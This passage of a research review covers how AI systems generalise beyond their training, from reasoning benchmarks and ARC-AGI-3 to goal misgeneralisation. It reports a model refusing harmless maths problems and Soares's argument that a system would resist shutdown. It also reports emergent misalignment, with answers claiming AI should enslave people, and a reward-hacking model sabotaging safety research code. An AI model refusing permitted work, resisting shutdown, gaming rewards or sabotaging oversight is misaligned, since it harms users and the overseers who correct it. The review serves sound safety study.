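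Recent experiments with controlled data mostly favour the second claim. In the physics tests, Chu and colleagues compared three sizes of model across 40 combinations of design and physical system. The largest model was best in 23, but in a quarter of the comparisons a larger model did worse than the smallest. Earlier training on other simulations made a model of the same size worse in 37.5% of the combinations. Size also helped mostly in familiar conditions. At speeds outside the training range, errors averaged 4.2 times those in training conditions for the small models and 6.3 times for the large ones.

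More varied data had a similarly limited effect. Chu and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size, one weighted towards simple simulations and the other with more of the complex ones. The second reduced the average error at unfamiliar speeds only from 0.436 to 0.424. Shen and colleagues found that pooling several collections of text for training improved detection on a collection left out, but performance stayed far below what a detector achieved on the collection it was trained on.

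These experiments can't rule out the first claim, because the results could change at a much larger scale. The detectors had at most 355 million adjustable weights, far fewer than current language models, and the three sizes of physics model covered only a small range.

The two claims are also compatible. Suppose a training set shows cows on grass, on beaches, in snow and in barns. It covers those backgrounds, but it also makes background in general a poor clue to whether a picture shows a cow, so a network is more likely to learn the cow's shape. It may then recognise a cow in a car park, even if no training picture showed one there. That would be real success in new conditions, though it would come from the variety of the pictures and not from their number alone.

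For many users, it is enough that the training data covers their conditions. A hospital needs a model that works with its scanner, whether or not the model was trained on scans from that type of scanner. The ability to handle conditions missing from the training data matters most when nobody can collect that data in advance, as with a new disease or a machine that does not exist yet.

### When the training data are secret

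To decide between the two claims for a particular model, researchers need a test whose conditions were absent from its training data, but most developers of the largest models do not publish those data. Suppose such a model correctly identifies 90% of the objects in a set of sketches. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model learned shapes well enough to recognise them in an unfamiliar style, trained on many similar sketches, or trained on the test pictures themselves, a problem called test contamination.

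Contamination becomes more likely as a test ages, because people copy its questions and answers to other websites and developers later collect those pages for training. Researchers can avoid exact copies by writing new questions after a model has finished training, as they also do for tests of reasoning, but the new questions may still closely resemble old ones. The argument that Recht and colleagues used against tuning does not rule out contamination either. Most of the models they studied had a known training set, but a model trained on much of the internet could have seen pictures from the website that supplied both ImageNet tests.

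Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to avoid the problem for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They collected about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an everyday photograph or street scene contains a certain kind of object. They looked for objects that were incidental to the scene or had an unusual form, reasoning that models learn little about these in training. They identified them by using CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched the picture. A question counted as hard if both models scored the match as poor, and as simple if only one did.

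GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right on 92.0% of ordinary items, 73.4% of simple ones and 65.1% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini fell from 91.1% to 63.5% on hard items, and eight open models also did much worse on them. The models often missed objects that were there, which would be dangerous in a car. When Lin and colleagues told the models to work step by step, Gemini's accuracy on hard items rose to 73.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items fell to 78.1%. All these models are well behind current ones, so these results do not show how accurate the best models are now.

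The test may also measure difficulty more than novelty. A bicycle half hidden behind a van is hard to see, even for a model that has trained on thousands of half-hidden bicycles. For open models, Lin and colleagues estimated how much of this material was in the training data and judged the overlap negligible. They couldn't do this for GPT-4o and Gemini, so they treated the drop in those models' accuracy as evidence that the items were out of distribution. The drop was similar in size to that of the open models, but a hard enough set of questions would cause such a drop even if it came from the training data.

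A direct experiment would remove one kind of situation from the training data, retrain the model and test it on that kind of situation. Researchers can do this with small models, much as Shen and colleagues did when they left out one subject area at a time. For the largest models, only the developers have the data and computers needed, and each attempt could cost about as much as training the original.

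## Do language models and agents reason reliably on unfamiliar problems?

Outside researchers cannot retrain the largest language models with one kind of problem left out, so they test reasoning in other ways. Some alter well-known problems, some train small models on data they control completely, and some invent puzzles that should not be in any model's training data. Most of the models they test write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. A model that writes correct steps for familiar problems may have learned a general method or may be repeating patterns from its training data, and only unfamiliar problems can show which.

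### Altering known problems

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems. It has been copied so widely that many models have probably trained on its questions and answers, a problem known as test contamination. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning required. Models' accuracy generally fell when only the numbers changed.

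Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65%, when researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, a problem might ask how many apples Ana picked over three days and mention that five of Sunday's apples were small. A model that subtracts the five is probably following a pattern from other word problems, where the numbers given are usually needed for the answer. But if the five apples were rotten, a careful reader might leave them out too. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from reasonable readings of ambiguous problems.

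Those models are long out of date. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov and colleagues altered maths problems in 13 ways, many of which scrambled the text or its layout. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while models with openly available weights lost far more. But on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked back and forth horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the lower score probably reflects trouble reading the problems rather than solving them.

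Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so the result is weak evidence of how well it reasons. A refusal usually does less harm than a confident wrong answer, but the model had no good reason to refuse a maths problem.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. The stronger models coped well with rewording, misspellings and odd formatting. But all four lost more than a fifth of their usual accuracy when the text included conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard part of the problem. They also did badly on problems with an impossible premise. If a cook used 15 of her 12 eggs, for example, a model might calculate how many were left instead of pointing out the mistake.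 But they reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing. The four included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better.

Researchers can also make a problem longer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.4 on logic problems of increasing size, each in two equivalent versions. A little chain of thought raised the model's accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. With more chain of thought, the model stayed nearly perfect up to a size of 1,024 but made mistakes at 2,048. The largest problems also presented the information differently, so length alone may not explain the mistakes.

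A model that is good at one kind of reasoning may not be good at another. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 remained nearly perfect on the longer proofs in one set of problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4, which were also leading models when they came out, did poorly even on very small ones.

Developers can train models on altered problems too, so GPT-5.4's small losses could come from sound reasoning, from practice with scrambled text, or from both. Researchers can separate these explanations only in models whose training data they know.

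### Is chain of thought a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on short strings of letters. The two main operations were moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that ABCD becomes NOPQ, and moving the first letter to the end, so that ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes out the intermediate string before the answer.

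In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the models on three of the four possible pairs of operations, then tested them on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. The training data included this operation in both positions, but never followed by itself. On problems like those in training, the models got every step and answer right. On the new pair, they wrote the correct intermediate steps but almost always gave the wrong answer, and only 0.01% of their full solutions were correct. The researchers think the models were copying the most similar solution from training.

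The opposite also happened when models trained on the two different operations in one order and were then tested on the reverse order. They always wrote the wrong steps and always gave the right answer, because ABCD becomes OPQN in either order. The models had kept using the order they had trained on, so their correct answers did not show that they had followed the instructions.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models on the task, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples. The table shows how often each model's output was exactly right.

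| Test problems | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30% | 9.96% |

The models failed on a single operation even though it is an easier problem. They seem to have learned to produce two steps whatever the question. The results with noise are harder to interpret, because some of the noise deleted or replaced letters in the string or the names of operations, which may have made some questions unanswerable.

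Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that puts an upper limit on the average loss on new problems, where loss measures error from 0 to a maximum of B. The limit is the training loss plus 2BΔ and a margin for sampling error, where Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and new distributions give to the same set of cases. If the new problems use a combination that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. A limit this high allows any loss from 0 to B, so, as with the limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved, it does not predict failure.

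In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to the study, arguing that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to reveal anything about reasoning in large ones. The current version of the study partly addresses this by including models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, as well as the two in the table, which have 8 and 14 billion. He also argues that the task is computation and not reasoning, because it never requires a choice between approaches. Large reasoning models often write "wait" and try something else, but these problems give a model no reason to do so.

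Goedecke's remaining objection is that the study doesn't compare the models with people, who also use familiar templates and often reason badly outside their own fields. This is a good reason not to call the models' reasoning fake, but it doesn't make the models more reliable. Someone who depends on a model's answer still needs to know when it is likely to be wrong.

### When familiar steps carry over

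Chain of thought could help with an unfamiliar problem by breaking it into familiar steps. Someone who can translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German without having seen an example. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a limit on the error of a model that works in this way:

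R ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

R is the average loss on the final answer, and R₁ to R_T are the losses on each of the T steps when everything before that step is correct. B is again the largest possible loss, and k is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in each step. The limit depends only on how well the model performs each step, so it applies even if the model has never seen the whole problem. But it can be very loose, because the multiplier Bk / ln 2 is more than 2k under the theorem's assumptions. With ten tokens per step the multiplier is over 20, so the limit is useful only if the model hardly ever gets a single step wrong.

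Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply five operations, such as reversing a string or duplicating each symbol, to strings of Greek letters. They kept the total number of training steps about the same and tested the model on chains of different lengths.

| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
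| Three steps, written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps, final answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Written steps made a large difference, and a model trained on three-step problems could often solve nine-step ones. It could also combine operations in new ways. When Liang and colleagues included one operation only in single-step training examples, the model still solved 67% to 87% of the nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

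Accuracy fell more on longer chains than their length alone would explain. A nine-step chain is equivalent to three chains of three steps, so if each succeeded 99.3% of the time, as in the shorter test, the model should have solved about 98% of the nine-step problems (0.993³). It solved 79.3%. Individual steps must have become less reliable, perhaps because long chains led to strings unlike those in training. Each written step normally included the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed this information, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

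The variety of its training data is a more likely explanation than size for why Qwen3-4B succeeded where the models in the mirage study failed. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is smaller than both of the fine-tuned models in that study. Five operations can form 125 chains of three, so a method that works for any chain is more useful than a separate routine for each, whereas a model that trains on three pairs can do perfectly well by learning three routines. But the two studies differed in other ways, including how much information each written step contained, and neither tested this explanation directly.

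Liang and colleagues then studied word problems. They chose sets of 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 maths problems. Each set differed from GSM8K in topic, complexity (measured by the number of steps) or the size of the answer. They fine-tuned two models on these sets and tested the models on GSM8K.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
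| Random sample | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Different topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different complexity | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Different answer sizes | 38.7% | 79.1% |
| Random sample, final answers only | 8.2% | 19.4% |

The shifts made almost no difference, but they were mild. Liang and colleagues describe them as shifts within one family of problems, and MetaMathQA includes many reworded GSM8K training problems. Qwen2.5-3B could already solve most of GSM8K before the experiment, so its earlier training must have covered similar mathematics. Llama2-7B provides better evidence because it started at 2.5%. The shifts lowered its score by at most 2.6 points. Even so, these results don't show that either model could handle an unfamiliar kind of mathematics.

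### How far do results on small models carry over?

Other controlled experiments suggest that models can often learn to recombine familiar skills but have much more trouble when a problem needs a new method. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training, 60% to 70% of the model's programs passed every test on unseen combinations of skills, such as a box that both rotates and moves, compared with almost none before. But it scored close to zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths.

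Models sometimes fail completely to combine skills they learned separately. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes a model that trained on two operations separately but never together. It scored 0% on their combination, and reinforcement learning did not help. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a likely reason, which is that a model that never produces a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. On chains of five operations, a model never found a correct solution by trial and error. After a short period of training on worked examples, only 77% of which had correct labels, it improved steadily.

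Models can also solve problems much longer than those they were trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small network trained on problems that needed at most four steps solved some that needed up to eleven. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on unseen combinations of string operations.

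In these experiments, a small model's success is stronger evidence about large models than its failure is. If a small model recombines its skills, general learning can produce this ability, and there is no obvious reason why larger networks should lack it. A small model's failure may result from narrow training data, whereas large models train on a huge variety of problems and ways of solving them. Fine-tuning a larger model on a few patterns, as in the mirage study, doesn't recreate that variety and may even train the model not to use what it learned earlier.

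Small models are more useful for finding out how a failure happens. Zhong (2026), in *emergent reasoning*, describes an experiment on whether a model uses the steps it writes. A small network learned to solve arithmetic problems in two steps, replacing every result with its remainder after division by 97. For 23 × 49 + 10, it would write 60 + 10 and then 70. If someone changes the 60 to 61, a network that uses the written step will answer 71, while one that works from the original question will still answer 70. Networks trained on error-free examples relied on the written step, but those trained on examples with enough errors in that step learned to ignore it. Zhong suggests that clean training examples may have the same effect in large models, but has not tested this.

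Unfamiliarity is also harder to define for a large model, because its training has several stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that a coding request in an odd format may resemble text from the first stage but nothing in the later training on following instructions. The model may then be able to write the code and still fail to do what the user asked. Claude's refusals of scrambled maths problems may have a similar cause.

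### Puzzles meant to be new

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to give solvers rules they did not meet in training. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. For example, the rule might be that every blue shape falls to the bottom of the grid. The rules use simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so people need no special knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, keeps some tasks private to make them harder to memorise.

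Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Its training therefore covered the format and general style of the puzzles, but not the rules in the test.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. An agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. An agent that needs many more moves than a person loses credit even if it finishes the game. According to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading model when the benchmark was released was 0.50%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9%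 with one that used OpenAI's own context management.

### Adaptation, practice or the harness?

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In a game, it shows the model the current state, passes on the model's chosen action and records what has happened. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long record has to be cut, and choosing which parts to keep is called context management. If an agent discovers that blue tiles open doors and the harness later drops that information, the agent wastes moves discovering it again.

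GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same day, so the 37.2-point difference is due to the harness and not to further training. With suitable help, the model could work out almost all of the games. Wang and colleagues argue more generally for judging such systems as a whole. They point out that adjusting a model's weights can't give it yesterday's news unless the data used for the adjustment contains that news, but a search tool can find it. They acknowledge that extra resources can, by definition, extend what a system can do. Which score is more useful depends on which resources will be available in use. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models, while a company that plans to use OpenAI's harness may care more about the higher score. Neither score measures how much that harness would help on a very different kind of task.

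The harness is a less likely explanation for the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Models may have become better at exploring new situations in general, or developers may have trained them on similar games. Outsiders cannot check whether developers did this, but once ARC Prize had published examples, anyone could create thousands more and train a model to explore, test the controls and look for a goal. The rules of each hidden game would still be new to such a model, but games of this type would no longer be out of distribution.

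The low scores in March are some evidence that earlier progress was fairly specific to the original grid puzzles. Models had done well on those puzzles more than a year before, yet the best of them scored almost nothing on the new games. ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates the contrast by rewarding efficiency, and its games also require planning and memory that a single puzzle does not. Still, a score from the day of release is a better measure of how a model handles something new than a score from six months later, when developers have had time to study the test. A fairer test of general adaptation would give GPT-6 Astra a type of puzzle that nobody had published by the time its training ended.

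### Succeeding half the time

A model that can solve a problem may not solve it reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures this with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

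On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Later models have longer horizons, but the gap shows how much the required success rate matters. A 50% chance of completing a task of nearly five hours may be very useful to a user who can check the result and try again, but a user who needs the agent to be right four times in five can trust it only with tasks about a tenth as long. Even 80% is a low standard for most work, and on the same curve, the 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes.

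The gap measures how consistently an agent succeeds, not how well it handles unfamiliar problems. METR did not choose the tasks for being unlike the training data, and an agent could fail one time in five on very familiar kinds of task. The horizons also average over many tasks, so they don't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks.

METR estimated that the agent had an 80% chance of completing a 27-minute task and a 50% chance of completing one of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the longer task were a series of about eleven 27-minute tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the agent would complete the whole series only about 9% of the time. Long tasks must therefore differ from a simple series of short ones, perhaps because agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. Neither of these time horizons measures whether an agent that completes such a task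 is still pursuing its intended goal in new conditions (the problem of goal misgeneralisation).

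## Do a system's goals carry over to new conditions as well as its skills?

A system may keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal, one that matched the intended goal only in training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and researchers first demonstrated it in simple video games. They disagree about whether much more capable systems would fail in the same way, and much of the disagreement is about what human evolution can teach us. A different kind of evidence has since come from language models, where training on one narrow task can change behaviour on many others.

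### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. All 100,000 computer-generated training levels had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. An agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the researchers intended.

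They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, so only the agents' inductive bias could favour one goal over the other. Going right was apparently easier to learn. The coin's position was a spurious feature, like the grass behind the cows.

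An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up quite often, because the coin is sometimes in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the small difference, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. A success rate of almost 60% might suggest that the agent had partly learned the intended goal, but here it is about what we would expect from an agent that had not learned it at all. (Langosco and colleagues scored their agents differently, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.)

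When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, and varying its position in more levels helped further. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that a method that favours the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance can work with variation in only 1% of levels.

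The kind of variation matters too. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within an area around that corner, the agent still tended to head for the corner unless the area was quite large. Heading for the corner probably remained a good strategy, since it always brought the agent close to the cheese.

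It can also be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents had two parts, a critic that estimated future reward and an actor that learned to choose actions the critic rated highly. The critic gave its highest ratings at the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. An engineer who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

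### Lost skills and wrong rewards

An agent can also fail in new conditions by losing its skill. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of the CoinRun agent, which could not play properly after a change in the picture's contrast. An agent that loses its skill may cause accidents, though a skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more harm.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a failure of skill with a failure of goal in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it had learned to follow an expert that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties.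 Its skill made its score worse than if it had done nothing, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from a wrongly specified reward because it can occur even when the reward is correct. The agent then scores badly by the same standard that its designers used in training. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded their agent for moving right, an agent that ignored the coin would have scored perfectly, and the mistake would have been in the reward.

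Shah and colleagues count a system as having a goal if its behaviour fits one. By their definition, the goal has misgeneralised if the system has the abilities it needs for the intended task in new conditions, but its behaviour fits some other task. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They showed it ten dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before it answered, so its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question.

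This definition is easier to apply to games than to classifiers. A network that labels cows by their background could count as bad at recognising cows or good at recognising grass. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between skills and goals is hard to draw for classifiers, which is one reason they studied agents.

An agent can also create new conditions through its own actions. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned continuously in a small world where it earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero,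 the trees died out permanently.

### Human evolution as a precedent

Some researchers think something similar has already happened to humans. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for their inclusive fitness, which is their success in passing on genes through their own children and through relatives. It produced people whose abilities still worked in conditions very different from ancestral ones, but whose motives did not track fitness there.

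Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that an AI's skills are likely to carry over to new conditions better than its goals, as happened in human evolution. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers. But our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about reproductive fitness. People today can reason about it, but they still enjoy good food for its own sake and have invented condoms. If success has no domain-general definition, as Cosmides and Tooby argued, it is not surprising that selection worked through many separate motives.

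Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment (the match between their goals and the intended ones) will fail at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky states the general claim as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which training can correct, but a system whose goal agrees with the intended one in every training case makes no errors that would reveal the difference. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that misjudges its jumps will die wherever the coin is, while an agent that just goes right loses reward only if the coin is not at the right end of the level.

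Soares adds that many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so different kinds of training lead to similar abilities. He sees no comparable reason for them to lead to similar goals. He also expects growing ability to undermine earlier safety training. A system can't pursue its goal after it has been switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever that goal is. It might accept shutdown in hundreds of training games but resist later, once it can work this out.

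The CoinRun results support the part of this argument about uncorrected goals, but they also show that a few well-chosen training levels can correct them. Soares worries about conditions so new that nobody could include them in training, so his prediction is hard to test in advance. He admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn.

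### Does evolution resemble training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution and gradient training work too differently for the comparison to hold. Evolution acts on genes, and each animal learns for itself. Nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Human abilities grew very quickly because culture let people pass on much more of what they learned. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that store what a network has learned, and language models already learn from human culture, so Pope sees no reason to expect AI to make a similar sudden jump.

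He also denies that modern tastes are a case of goals surviving a change of conditions. A person who loves ice cream acquired that taste by eating ice cream, rather than carrying it over from the Pleistocene. On this view, a modern upbringing is more like training a new network on new data than like moving the coin after training.

*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't justify rejecting all evidence from evolution. Pope's argument is a good reason not to predict the speed of AI progress from human history, but it is a much weaker answer to Yudkowsky's point about goals, which applies to any training that evaluates a system by its results.

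Beren Millidge has argued, contrary to Yudkowsky, that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. As Byrnes explains it, people usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he is firmly against making one. People could therefore teach an AI preferences about things that neither they nor the AI can yet do.

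Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and suggests an analogy with a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible inborn drives, such as a liking for sweet food. She tested them in Africa, then left. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress hunger. People created these new conditions themselves by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Experiments can show whether an idea is true in almost any field, but Byrnes thinks there is no comparable test of whether an outcome is good.

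Others think Ev should be fairly pleased, because most people still want children and humans have not died out. Byrnes answers that this depends on exactly what she wanted, which the story doesn't specify. His main point is that she would be surprised, and that AI developers may be surprised in the same way.

The two sides differ partly over supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and correct them. If people can follow what an AI is doing as its options change, they can keep giving feedback on new cases, as Millidge expects. If the AI develops ideas and technologies that people don't understand, nobody may notice that its goal no longer fits. Byrnes judged in early 2025 that publicly available models could not yet build on their own ideas to any significant degree, so their good behaviour could not show which side was right. Optimists also think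 training can give a system a general motive to be helpful, while pessimists expect a motive that fits only the situations the system has met.

Human values could be a guide here, but their origin is also disputed. Pope helped develop shard theory, which holds that people's values form as general learning builds on fairly simple inborn rewards. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised it in *The heritability of human values* (2022), arguing that evolved, heritable predispositions shape values. He cites research on twins and other relatives, in which genetic differences account for part of the variation in traits such as political and religious attitudes. If Miller is right, children are born with a good deal of task-specific content, and the fact that most of them acquire decent values is weak evidence about what a network that starts from random weights will learn to value.

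However, heritability measures how much of the difference between people is explained by genes, not how much content is inborn. The number of legs people are born with has a heritability close to zero, although genes specify legs. An inherited temperament could also affect people's values indirectly, by changing the experiences they seek out. Miller's evidence shows that genes influence values, but it can't show whether they do so through detailed inborn content.

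### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can use language models to test how far a change in behavior spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

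Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The model must therefore have learned more than how to write insecure code. One explanation is that language models learn from their training text to imitate many kinds of people. A malicious person might secretly give someone unsafe code, so training on such examples makes the model more like a malicious person in general. Giving the same code to a teacher who asked for it is not evidence of malice.

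This differs somewhat from the failure in CoinRun, because here the researchers deliberately trained the model to behave badly. They did not expect the bad behaviour to spread as far as it did.

Later studies disagree about how dependable the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. But a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found consistent misalignment over repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. It also found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to reverse the effect almost at once. Narrow training can clearly cause broad misconduct,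 but developers cannot assume that it will in any particular model.

The misconduct does not spread evenly either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared a model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training examples, before any fine-tuning. The less similar the two were, the less misaligned the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, in all twelve settings tested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Much of the effect therefore looks like ordinary generalisation to similar cases, although cases that are similar in the network's internal activity don't always look similar to people.

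### From cheating to sabotage

The same thing can happen without deliberately bad examples, when a model learns to reward hack. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a test report success when the program doesn't work. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks worked. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time.

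The flawed scoring had rewarded cheating but never sabotage, so a wrongly specified reward in one domain had changed the model's conduct in others. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but much less of the wider misconduct followed. This resembles the result with code requested for teaching, where the effects of the same behaviour also depended on what it implied about the model. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks on which they knew the tricks would work.

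### Can good conduct spread as well?

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether a model's goals carry over to new conditions. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and business. They then trained another model on these conversations, rewarding it for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations made up 5% of its reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training but only the standard data. The model rewarded for good conduct did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on three evaluations.

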